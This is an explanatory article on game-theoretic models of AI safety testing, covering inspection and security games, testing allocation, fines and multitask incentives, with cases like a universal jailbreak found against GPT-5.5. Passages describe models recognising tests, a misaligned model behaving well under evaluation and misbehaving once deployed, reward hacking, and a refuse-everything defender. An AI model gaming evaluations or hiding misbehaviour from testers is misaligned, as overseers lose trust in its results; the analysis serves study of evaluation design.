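# Game-theoretic models of safety evaluation when developers strategically shape what evaluators observe

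## Who the players are and what each can see

An AI safety evaluation tests how dangerous an AI system could be, or how well its safeguards hold, usually before the developer releases it. Some research uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, to model the test as an interaction between two parties. The evaluator designs and runs the test and acts on the result. The developer built the system, gains or loses depending on the result, knows something about what the test will contain, and can influence what it shows. Some papers call the evaluator an auditor, regulator or principal, and the developer a provider, platform, trainer or agent.

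OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through such tests in April 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had two pre-release versions for eight days, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation from company documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards against misuse for hacking. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This was a way of prompting that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI released the model, and said its own external testers had confirmed the fix, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*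 reports.

Short testing windows are common. AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by miclchen's count. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days where they used to get weeks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes AISI's warning that its findings on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, were interim results from a "compressed testing window".

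A developer can know the broad areas of testing long before it has a finished model. The EU code singles out four categories of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code also requires a safety report that covers external evaluations before release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The evaluator may have only a week to test the finished model.

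### The parts of the game

The formal models have the same basic structure. The system has some true level of safety, which the developer usually knows better than the evaluator. The developer takes an action, and an observation channel then produces a result. The channel is everything that lies between the system's true safety and what the evaluator sees (test items, access, answers, noise, reports). The evaluator uses the result to decide whether to approve, investigate or block the system. Each side then receives a payoff that depends on different things.

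Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, fill in every part. Their auditor watches several kinds of harm, numbered $j$. Each starts at a baseline level $h_j$. The developer puts an amount $m_j$ of mitigation (work that reduces real harm) into each, which leaves residual harm $g_j(h_j, m_j)$. The auditor controls how observable each kind of harm is, a score $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1. That score is the product of coverage, here the share of investigating capacity the auditor reserves for harm $j$, and the informativeness of the statistic, which suffers because the audit adds noise to protect the people in the data. The developer sees the audit plan and chooses its mitigation to minimise

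$$\sum_j \eta_j \, g_j(h_j, m_j) + C(m),$$

where $C(m)$ is the cost of the work. The auditor chooses the plan to minimise

$$\sum_j w_j (1-\eta_j)\, g_j(h_j, m_j^*),$$

where $w_j$ is the social importance of harm $j$ and $m_j^*$ is the mitigation the developer settles on in reply.

A harm the audit cannot see ($\eta_j = 0$) drops out of the developer's sum but counts in full in the auditor's. The two sides' interests still partly align, since more mitigation lowers residual harm in both sums, but they disagree about how much mitigation is worthwhile and where it should go. Burnat and Davidson caution that $\eta_j$ is a score, not a probability of detection, so the auditor's sum is a design target rather than a forecast of undetected harm.

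Game models usually have one player both test an AI system and decide whether to release it. In the GPT-5.5 case, AISI tested the system, but OpenAI decided whether to release it.

### Five ways to influence the result

The developer's action can take several forms, and the formal models differ mainly in which one they allow.

- It can shift mitigation. A developer who expects little follow-up on one category of failure moves safety work to the categories that will get more, as in Burnat and Davidson's game.
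- It can patch the failures that testers find. OpenAI describes this as routine for GPT-5.6: when someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, mitigates it and retests.
- It can answer auditors differently from users. Some smartphones run software that boosts performance during common benchmarks, an example from Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.
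- It can inflate a score at a cost. Long answers can raise marks on HealthBench, a test of health advice, without making the advice better, and needlessly long ones are less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore corrects for length. Before the correction GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1; after it GPT-5.1 trails by 50.9 to 57.7. (Nothing in the card suggests that anyone lengthened the answers on purpose.)
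- It can select what the evaluator sees. Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September 2026, though it gave access to similar US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Shifting mitigation and patching both change the system, so a better result reflects some real improvement, though possibly only where someone looked. Giving auditors special answers and inflating scores are falsification, because they change the result while the system in use stays as safe as before. Selection changes only which results reach the evaluator, not the system or any single test.

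Everyone wants some of this conduct, such as a developer fixing a jailbreak that a tester reports. But if the model passes a retest after the fix, the evaluator has weak evidence about the failures that nobody found.

### Moving first and moving second

A player's best response is the action that serves it best given what the other player does. Suppose an evaluator loses 1 by testing for one kind of harm, and the developer loses 2 by preventing that harm. If the developer skips prevention and the evaluator doesn't test, the public suffers harm of 10, which the evaluator counts as its own loss. If the developer skips prevention but the evaluator tests, the test catches the problem in time, and the developer loses 5 to delay and repairs.

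| | Developer mitigates | Developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator tests | evaluator 1, developer 2 | evaluator 1, developer 5 |
| Evaluator does not test | evaluator 0, developer 2 | evaluator 10, developer 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the developer always mitigates, the evaluator does better by not testing, but if the evaluator never tests, the developer does better by skipping mitigation. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called playing mixed strategies. The evaluator tests 40% of the time, so the developer loses an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 by skipping, the same as by mitigating. The developer skips 10% of the time, so the evaluator loses an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 by not testing, the same as by testing.

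Now suppose the evaluator commits to a testing rate of 41%, announcing it beforehand and keeping to it whatever happens. The developer then does better to mitigate every time, and the evaluator's average loss falls from 1 to 0.41 with almost no extra testing. A game in which one side commits and the other observes the commitment and best-responds is called a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, describe the leader's strategy as "the best response to the best response". The gain depends entirely on the evaluator keeping this commitment. Once the developer has mitigated, testing wastes money, and a developer who expects the evaluator to drop the test will sometimes skip mitigation again.

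At exactly 40% the developer is indifferent, so the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. Zhang and colleagues assume optimistic tie-breaking, in which an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the evaluator's loss is 0.4. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the follower does what is worst for the leader, and the loss is 6.4. The extra percentage point in the announced rate removes the tie.

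An evaluator who knows nothing about the developer's costs can use a minimax design, the testing policy with the smallest worst-case loss over everything the developer could do. In the example, that means testing every time, for a guaranteed loss of 1. The 41% policy has a lower expected loss, but only if the figures 2 and 5 are right. If mitigation actually costs the developer 3, deterrence requires a testing rate of 60%. At 41%, the developer would always skip mitigation, and the evaluator would lose about 6.3 on average.

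These two designs differ because the game is general-sum, meaning that one side's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. In a zero-sum game it always is, so a follower who pursues its own interest also does the leader the most damage, and planning for a self-interested opponent is the same as planning for the worst case. The order of moves also stops mattering if both sides can randomise, because the Nash and Stackelberg outcomes then coincide by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They model AI governance as general-sum because firms and regulators have different objectives that are not simply opposite. Theorists sometimes assume a zero-sum game for convenience. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) does so because the assumption gives helpfulness and harmfulness precise definitions that a proof can use, and it concedes that most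 real interactions may not be zero-sum.

### Who leads, and what the follower observes

The developer also benefits from moving first. Suppose it could visibly commit to skipping the work in 9% of its releases. The evaluator would then lose 0.9 on average by not testing, which is less than it would lose by testing, so it would not test. The developer's average loss would fall from 2 to 1.82. The evaluator would lose 0.9, whereas it could have limited its loss to 0.41 by moving first.

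Zhang and colleagues argue that who should move first depends on the kind of AI. Firms should lead in civil uses such as product recommendation, where a mistake does limited damage and a regulator can hardly foresee how the technology will develop. The regulator should lead in safety-critical and military uses, and for any system above a set threshold of capability. In practice, the order for today's most capable models is mixed. Rule-makers have moved first by naming risk categories, developers then build their models, and evaluators choose many of the specific test items afterwards. Developers also have an earlier move, because access is voluntary and they decide whether an outside evaluator takes part at all. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios.

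How much the follower can see of the leader's policy matters as much as who moves first. Much of the theory comes from security games, in which a defender spreads limited patrols over several targets and an attacker chooses one to strike. These models usually assume that the defender commits to patrol probabilities and that the attacker learns those probabilities but not where today's patrols are. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) traces a dispute among economists over how much commitment is worth when the follower observes it imperfectly. A 1995 paper by Kyle Bagwell questioned the value of committing to a fixed action when observation is noisy, but later work found that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps the advantage. Real cases can also fall between full commitment and none. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) works out solutions for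 these cases, measuring the leader's power to commit by how much the follower can observe.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, admit that nobody fully observes an audit policy in practice, but defend the assumption as conservative because a policy that survives partial leakage should also survive when less leaks. That reasoning is sound for a test that works by surprise but less safe for one that works by deterrence. In the example above, a developer who never hears about the 41% rate and guesses that testing is rare skips the work, leaving the evaluator with the loss of 6.3. The evaluator therefore wants the testing rate to be public and only the outcome of each random draw to be secret.

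### The developer and the AI model

The AI system itself may behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote during evaluations, including the line "Possibly this is a clue for a policy test." UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models, when prompted, can reliably tell alignment evaluations from ordinary deployment data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

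Kovařík and colleagues analyse this as a separate game, in which a company runs a model on 1,000 tests, deploys it only if it never misbehaves, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned model that cannot tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from behaving well, does best by misbehaving on about one input in a thousand. This gives it a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, about ten harmful acts in deployment. A misaligned model that can always tell the difference behaves well in every test and misbehaves once deployed, so adding more tests will not expose it.

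The company in that story is the evaluator, but in the games about developers it is the one being evaluated, and it decides on budgets, fixes, release dates and which version to submit. One company can be in both positions in the same week, trying to find out what its model is hiding while deciding what to show a regulator. Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the impulse to deceive evaluators had so far come mostly from humans, and Kim and colleagues deliberately treat people and institutions, rather than the model, as the agents.

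Treating a developer as a player assumes that it acts as if it were weighing gains against losses, not that it has bad intent. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that came to resemble the crop around them, without any planning, because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. Similarly, if a company gives more staff to the teams whose numbers appear in its release review, its safety work will move toward what the review measures, even if nobody decides to hide anything. The same mathematics applies to that company and to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software written to recognise an emissions test.

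The stronger assumption in Burnat and Davidson's single-round game is that the developer, who can read the audit plan, finds the optimal reply to it. Burnat and Davidson leave open whether real developers respond to announced audit plans this way, and the improvements they report come from simulated developers who respond optimally.

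## Allocating limited testing effort: leader-follower and minimax designs

An evaluator with a week to test a new model must choose which risks to check, and a developer who can predict that choice knows which ones the evaluator will skip. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when they modeled inspectors looking for nuclear tests.

### From arms control to audits

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows a rule it might gain by breaking. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced these games in 1962 and 1963 because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) recounts that researchers mostly studied a nuclear test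 ban until about 1968 and paid little attention to statistics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led them to study nuclear material accounting, so their models had to allow for measurement errors. From 1985 they worked on treaties covering missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. The method also spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring, applications that *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys.

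In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee, who can count the visits, breaks the rule at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution that also covers repeated violations. If getting caught only ends the game, the inspector does best to be equally likely to visit in each period, so with one visit and three periods a violation succeeds two times in three. If getting caught also carries a penalty equal to the reward for a successful violation, the inspector should tend to hold the visit back, using it in the first, second or third period with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An unused visit deters violations, because the inspectee risks nothing once the inspector has no visits left. With the penalty, the inspectee's expected gain falls from 2/3 of the reward to 1/2.

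In Michael Maschler's 1966 version, the inspector commits to the randomised schedule by announcing it and following it with something like a roulette wheel whose odds anyone can check. The inspection probabilities stay essentially the same, but the inspectee now obeys the rule for as long as any visits remain. An announced testing rate of 41% had the same effect on the developer who could skip mitigation. Von Stengel argues that the inspector is the natural leader in these games because a party with a legal duty cannot openly declare that it will violate that duty. This argument is weaker for an AI developer whose cooperation with testers is voluntary.

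Security games, which computer scientists have studied since the 2000s, spread guards over targets instead of visits over periods. The coverage of target $t$, written $c_t$, is the probability that a guard is there. Each target has four payoffs: the defender's and the attacker's if the attacker strikes while a guard is there, $U_d^c(t)$ and $U_a^c(t)$, and the same two if no guard is there, $U_d^u(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. An attack on $t$ therefore gives the defender, on average,

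$$c_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t),$$

and gives the attacker the same expression with $a$ in place of $d$. A guard always makes an attack on that target better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The attacker, who knows the coverage of every target, strikes wherever its own expected payoff is highest.

Los Angeles airport police used software built on this model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used it to assign marshals to flights. None of these deployed versions was zero-sum. One reason, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, is that an attacker also cares about the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

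*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applied the security model to auditing. In its main example, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason, and chooses a punishment as well as the coverage. The follow-up *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) has several auditors, each of whom can inspect only some targets because they lack the expertise or authority for the rest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has one auditor facing many different parties at once, and guarantees the auditor's result even at the pessimistic equilibrium, the one worst for the auditor.

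### Two areas and one test

Suppose an evaluator has time to test only one of two risk areas, A and B, and the developer saves money by skimping on the safety work in one of them. If the evaluator tests that area, it finds the failure and the developer fixes it before release. Otherwise the failure causes 6 units of harm in area A or 3 in area B. The evaluator tests A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. The expected harm is $6(1-p)$ if the developer skimps on A and $3p$ if it skimps on B.

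An evaluator who knows nothing about the developer can make these two amounts equal. Solving $6(1-p) = 3p$ gives $p = 2/3$, and the expected harm is 2 wherever the developer skimps. This is the minimax design, since any other $p$ raises the expected harm in one of the areas above 2.

Now suppose the evaluator learns what the developer stands to gain. Undetected skimping is worth 2 to the developer in A and 4 in B, perhaps because the work in B would delay the release longer. Detected skimping is worth nothing. The developer's expected gain is $2(1-p)$ from skimping on A and $4p$ from skimping on B, and these are equal at $p = 1/3$. If the evaluator tests A less often than that, the developer skimps on A; if it tests A more often, the developer skimps on B.

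| Chance of testing A | Harm if developer skimps on A | Harm if developer skimps on B | What this developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | skimps on A |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1 | indifferent |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | skimps on B |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | skimps on B |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | skimps on B |

The leader-follower optimum is $p = 1/3$, with harm of 1, provided the developer chooses B when indifferent. If it might choose A instead, the evaluator can test A 34% of the time, which makes the developer strictly prefer B and raises the harm only to 1.02.

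The evaluator now tests B twice as often as A, even though a failure in A does twice as much harm. The developer has less to gain from skimping in A, so testing A a third of the time is enough to deter it from skimping there. The evaluator can use the rest of its effort to catch skimping in B, where the developer will do it. The minimax design equalises the harm across the two areas, while the leader-follower design equalises the developer's temptation to skimp, at 4/3 in each.

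### What knowledge of the developer's motives is worth

In this example, knowing the developer's gains lets the evaluator cut the harm from 2 to 1. But if the evaluator misjudges those gains and the developer skimps on A, the harm at $p = 1/3$ is 4, twice the most it can be under the minimax design.

Even a small misjudgement can change the developer's choice. At a given $p$, the developer prefers B only if the ratio of its gain in A to its gain in B is less than $p/(1-p)$. The true ratio is 1/2, which is exactly the limit at $p = 1/3$. If the evaluator tests the two areas equally often, the developer prefers B at any ratio below 1, and the evaluator expects harm of 1.5 if its estimate is roughly right and 3 if it is badly wrong. Most policies between the two designs therefore make more sense than the exact leader-follower optimum, which leaves no room for error.

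Whether an evaluator should rely on an estimate of motives depends on how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the developer will skimp on A, contrary to the estimate. The leader-follower policy then has expected harm of $(1-q) \times 1 + q \times 4 = 1 + 3q$, which is below 2 only if $q$ is below 1/3. This threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but the calculation is easy to repeat with others.

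The developer also has a reason to mislead the evaluator about its motives. If a developer's gains are reversed, to 4 in A and 2 in B, and the evaluator knows this, the evaluator tests A two-thirds of the time and the developer's expected gain is 4/3. If the developer persuades the evaluator that its gains are 2 in A and 4 in B, the evaluator tests A only a third of the time. The developer then skimps on A, its expected gain doubles to 8/3, and the harm doubles to 4. An estimate based on what the developer says about its priorities is therefore much less useful than one based on evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as where it has put its staff.

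*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out that the leader, here the evaluator, must know the follower's payoffs to find its best policy, but a follower who can see the coverage, here the developer, can work out its best reply without knowing the leader's payoffs.

### Fines and deterrence

So far the developer always skimps somewhere, because it loses nothing but the hoped-for gain if a test catches it. Suppose it must also pay a fine $F$ when that happens. Its expected gain becomes $2(1-p) - Fp$ from skimping on A and $4p - F(1-p)$ from skimping on B. It does the work properly in both areas if neither amount is positive, which requires

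$$\frac{2}{2+F} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{F}{4+F}.$$

Some value of $p$ satisfies both conditions only if $F^2 \ge 8$, so the fine must be at least $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. At that level, the evaluator has to test A about 41% of the time, and the developer is indifferent. Any larger fine makes the developer strictly prefer to do the work, and the harm falls to zero.

The 8 is the product of the two gains. With two areas and one test, the fine must be at least the geometric mean of the gains, which is less than the larger gain because a developer who gets caught loses the gain as well as paying the fine. The minimum fine grows with the number of areas. With one test and the same gain $g$ in each of $n$ areas, it is $(n-1)g$. With four areas, the number of risk categories in the EU code, it is $3g$, or $g$ if the evaluator can test two of them.

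Fines that are too small to deter slightly increase harm in this example. With a fine of 2, the evaluator's best strategy is to test A 40% of the time, which results in harm of 1.2, compared with 1 without a fine. The evaluator tests B more often than A, so a fine reduces B's appeal to the developer more than A's. To keep the developer from moving to A, the evaluator has to test A more, and it then misses more failures in B. Harm rises to about 1.24 as the fine approaches 2.83, then drops to zero.

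In the game of Blocki and colleagues punishment also costs the defender something. They follow the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed law enforcement as a choice of how much to spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them. Their defender picks a punishment $x$ between 0 and 1 and pays $ax$ for it whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because a hospital with harsh fines becomes a fearful and less productive place to work. If a fine of $F$ cost the evaluator $aF$ in the two-area example, it would choose either no fine or a fine of 2.83, and the fine would be worthwhile only if $a$ were below about 0.35. Nothing in between makes sense, because the evaluator would be paying for extra harm. (The same kind of irregularity makes audit games harder to solve by computer than security games.)

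The example partly supports the argument that testing achieves little without penalties or other commitments. With no testing, the developer would skimp on B and the harm would be 3. Testing without a fine reduces the harm to 1, but this depends on the evaluator committing to its announced testing rate and the developer committing to fix whatever the test finds before release. If the developer releases the system unfixed, the harm returns to 3 no matter how much the evaluator tests. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI controlled the fix, and AISI could not check the final version.

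Penalties also achieve little without testing. Suppose nobody tests before release, and failures are discovered afterwards one time in ten. The penalty would then have to be 36 to deter a gain of 4, since the developer keeps the 4 nine times in ten. A test before release cuts the necessary penalty to 2.83. I would therefore judge testing by how much it reduces the penalties, promises and trust that would otherwise be necessary, rather than by whether it works on its own.

 

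A large fine also reduces how much the evaluator needs to know. An evaluator that tosses a coin to choose between A and B deters every developer whose gains are both smaller than the fine, so it needs only an upper limit on the gains, not their ratio. But tests make mistakes, and a developer who did all the work still pays the fine after a false alarm. An outside evaluator that depends on voluntary access usually can't impose a fine. The nearest equivalents are a delayed release and the embarrassment of a bad published result, and the evaluator only partly controls either.

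### When a zero-sum model works and when it misleads

The minimax design tests A with probability $6/(6+3)$, which depends only on the harms, while the leader-follower design tests A with probability $2/(2+4)$, which depends only on the developer's gains. The two probabilities are equal whenever the gains are in the same ratio as the harms. This is true of zero-sum payoffs, where the gains are 6 and 3, but also of gains of 2 and 1.

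*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker finds the targets equally appealing, but the defender values them differently. The defender minimizes the attacker's best payoff by covering each target a third of the time, but maximizes its own guaranteed payoff by covering them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

An evaluator who treats the game as zero-sum assumes that the developer wants to cause as much harm as possible, though few developers do. In the two-area example, making this assumption increases harm by 1 but ensures that it cannot exceed 2, which can be a reasonable tradeoff.

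A zero-sum model can mislead more seriously when its score leaves out something that matters. Some researchers train language models through a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which the defender scores −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker scores the opposite. If refusing every request never causes harm, a defender that always refuses scores 0 against every attacker, which is the highest possible score. Refusing everything is therefore an optimal strategy, and it forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy. The resulting system is perfectly safe by this measure but useless. La Malfa and colleagues instead propose choosing, among the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

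Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, keep the game zero-sum but include more in the score. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof relies on a refusal scoring exactly zero, so that a defender whose answer scored lower would do better by refusing. But a defender that refuses everything also meets this condition, so the theorem does not rule it out. In training, Liu and colleagues therefore start half of the attacker's prompts from harmless requests, and the attacker wins a point if the defender refuses one of those.

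The problem occurs in practice. In comparisons by Liu and colleagues, a rival training method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful answers from one Llama model, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered on one benchmark from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Liu and colleagues' method, the model answered about 95% of them.

Similarly, if an evaluator's test counts only harmful answers, a developer can pass it with a model that refuses everything in the tested areas, and the test will not record what users lose. The evaluator can prevent this by also scoring the model's responses to harmless requests in those areas.

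### Reviewers and risk areas

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide how to assign reviewers to an AI system. The targets are areas of use, such as coding, medicine and law. The guards are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. The payoffs differ by area because a model may make more errors in coding, but its rarer errors in medicine can do far more harm. The auditing organisation solves the game to decide how much reviewing effort to put into each area. The reviewers then test the model there, for instance by trying to jailbreak it. In a longer version of the paper, Kim and colleagues say that the audit plans would be randomised and account for each reviewer's expertise.

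This is a proposal without experiments, published in a conference track for new ideas. As evidence, Kim and colleagues point to the record of security games elsewhere, including savings of more than $100 million for the US government. That record shows that agencies can compute and use such schedules, but it is weak evidence that the approach would work for AI evaluation, where targets and payoffs are much harder to specify than at an airport.

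Kim and colleagues list many of the difficulties themselves. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters rather than average error, and nobody has a settled way to estimate them. Models and attackers change over time. Many tasks combine several skills, so it isn't clear what should count as one target. The evaluator would have to learn how attackers behave from limited data, such as logs of past jailbreaks. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no existing framework handles all of them together.

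In the two-area example, suppose a test of the right area finds the failure only half the time. The minimax design is then to test A every time, which limits the expected harm to 3 in either area. The leader-follower design is to test B every time. This makes the developer's expected gain 2 in both areas, but the expected harm is 1.5 if it chooses B and 6 if it chooses A. With perfect tests, the two designs differed only in how often to test each area, whereas here one always tests A and the other always tests B. An evaluator who doesn't know how often its reviewers miss failures can't tell which of these cases applies.

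The proposal is also ambiguous about whether the attacker is someone who exploits lightly monitored areas or stands for uncertainty about where failures occur. If it stands for uncertainty, there are no attacker gains to estimate and nothing responds to an announced plan, so the leader-follower calculation does not apply. The evaluator should then use the minimax design, or weight each area by how often it expects failures there.

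### Whether the developer sees the coverage

The leader-follower design assumes that the developer knows the testing probabilities. Blocki and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where a good system stays secure even if everyone knows how it works. They add that an adversary may learn the audit strategy by watching the auditor or because the auditor publishes it.

Suppose instead that the developer sees nothing, and both sides choose at the same time. In the Nash equilibrium of the two-area example, the evaluator still tests A a third of the time, but the developer now skimps on A a third of the time and on B otherwise. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves more generally that every leader-follower strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A defender who uses such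 a strategy is therefore playing an equilibrium strategy whether or not the attacker is watching.

However, the harm rises from 1 when the developer can see the coverage to 2 in the simultaneous game. The minimax design also gives a harm of 2, but it doesn't require knowing the developer's gains and avoids the risk of a harm of 4. So if the coverage is hidden, using an estimate of the developer's gains doesn't help the evaluator.

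Partial observation can be worse than none. Suppose the evaluator tests A 34% of the time but doesn't say so, and the developer estimates the rate from the last ten tests. If A came up three times or fewer, the developer concludes that the rate is below a third and skimps on A. This happens 54% of the time, and the expected harm is about 2.6, higher than under the minimax design. Testing the two areas equally often would reduce it to about 1.8, because ten tests would then be much less likely to mislead the developer. A developer may see only a handful of evaluations a year, far fewer observations than an attacker can make by watching an airport for weeks, so an evaluator who doesn't publish its testing rates should leave a wide margin.

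The theorem also assumes that the attacker strikes one target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* finds that when the attacker can strike several at once, the leader-follower strategy is not a Nash strategy in a relatively large share of simulated games. In those games, the defender has to know whether the attacker is watching before it can choose a policy. AI developers are like the attacker with several targets, since they can neglect several risk areas at once, each to a different degree.

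## How developers shift safety work toward what is measured

A developer can neglect several risk areas at once, so it has to decide how much work to do in each. Economists have studied the same decision for employees whose bosses can measure only part of the job.

### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over some reformers' proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

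If teaching were a single task, the reformers would have a good case, because a bonus would simply produce more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead give the employee several tasks. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer, and let $k$ be the amount of task 2 that the employee drops for each extra unit of task 1. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of task 1 is

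$$V_1 - k\,V_2.$$

If the tasks don't compete ($k = 0$), the best bonus is the full value of task 1, $V_1$. If each hour of drilling displaces an hour of something equally valuable, the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure drilling perfectly. If doing one task makes the other easier, $k$ is negative and the best bonus is larger than $V_1$. If the employee dislikes risk, noise in the measurement also lowers the best bonus.

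Their first proposition concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful the contractor is, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. With any bonus for speed, the contractor would spend every hour on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay only the fixed fee.

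Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. An AI developer could do something similar by funding work on hard-to-test risks from a budget that doesn't depend on test results. But the case for a fixed fee assumes that workers will do some work without a bonus. If a developer would do no safety work in an untested area anyway, lowering the stakes of tests in other areas doesn't protect any work there.

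Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same argument to AI systems during training. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the evaluation affects the agent's behaviour. If a dimension's true importance is $w_i$, the agent gives it weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$ when the evaluation leaves it out, and $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ when the evaluation rewards it at rate $r_i$. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than is ideal, and usually puts in less.

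They also argue that the problem grows without limit as AI agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools have 45 pairs and 100 tools have 4,950, so testing budgets will probably not keep up. The tested share of quality would shrink, but the misallocation of effort need not grow. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality rises with the square root of effort, the evaluation rewards each covered dimension at its true importance, and $\lambda$ is one half. A covered dimension then gets four times the effort of an uncovered one. If the evaluation covers five dimensions out of ten, each uncovered dimension gets 40% of its ideal effort. If it covers five out of 100, each uncovered dimension gets 87%, because the effort diverted to the five covered dimensions is spread over 95 others. The evaluator does learn less about the system, since its results describe a twentieth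 of it instead of half.

### Observing harm through noise

In the schools example, the employer can measure some things and not others, whereas the evaluator in Burnat and Davidson's game observes every area to some degree and chooses the degree for each. Its evidence comes from people's data, which it must protect with differential privacy. A calculation on personal data is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, so the result reveals little about that person. The probability can change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget. A smaller budget gives more privacy but requires more random noise.

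The evaluator receives one noisy statistic for each area of harm, such as an error rate for one group of users. It announces two divisions in advance.

- The follow-up shares $\pi_j$ divide its investigating capacity among the areas and add up to 1.
- The privacy budgets $\varepsilon_j$ divide a total budget $\varepsilon_{\text{tot}}$, because each released statistic uses up some privacy. With one standard kind of noise, halving an area's budget doubles the typical size of the noise.

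A function $\alpha_j(\varepsilon_j)$ converts the privacy budget into informativeness, which is 0 with no budget and approaches 1 as the budget grows. The examples use $1 - e^{-\kappa_j \varepsilon_j}$, where a larger $\kappa_j$ means that the statistic becomes informative with less budget. As before, the observability of an area is $\eta_j = \pi_j\,\alpha_j(\varepsilon_j)$, so it is zero if nobody follows up on the statistic or if the statistic is pure noise.

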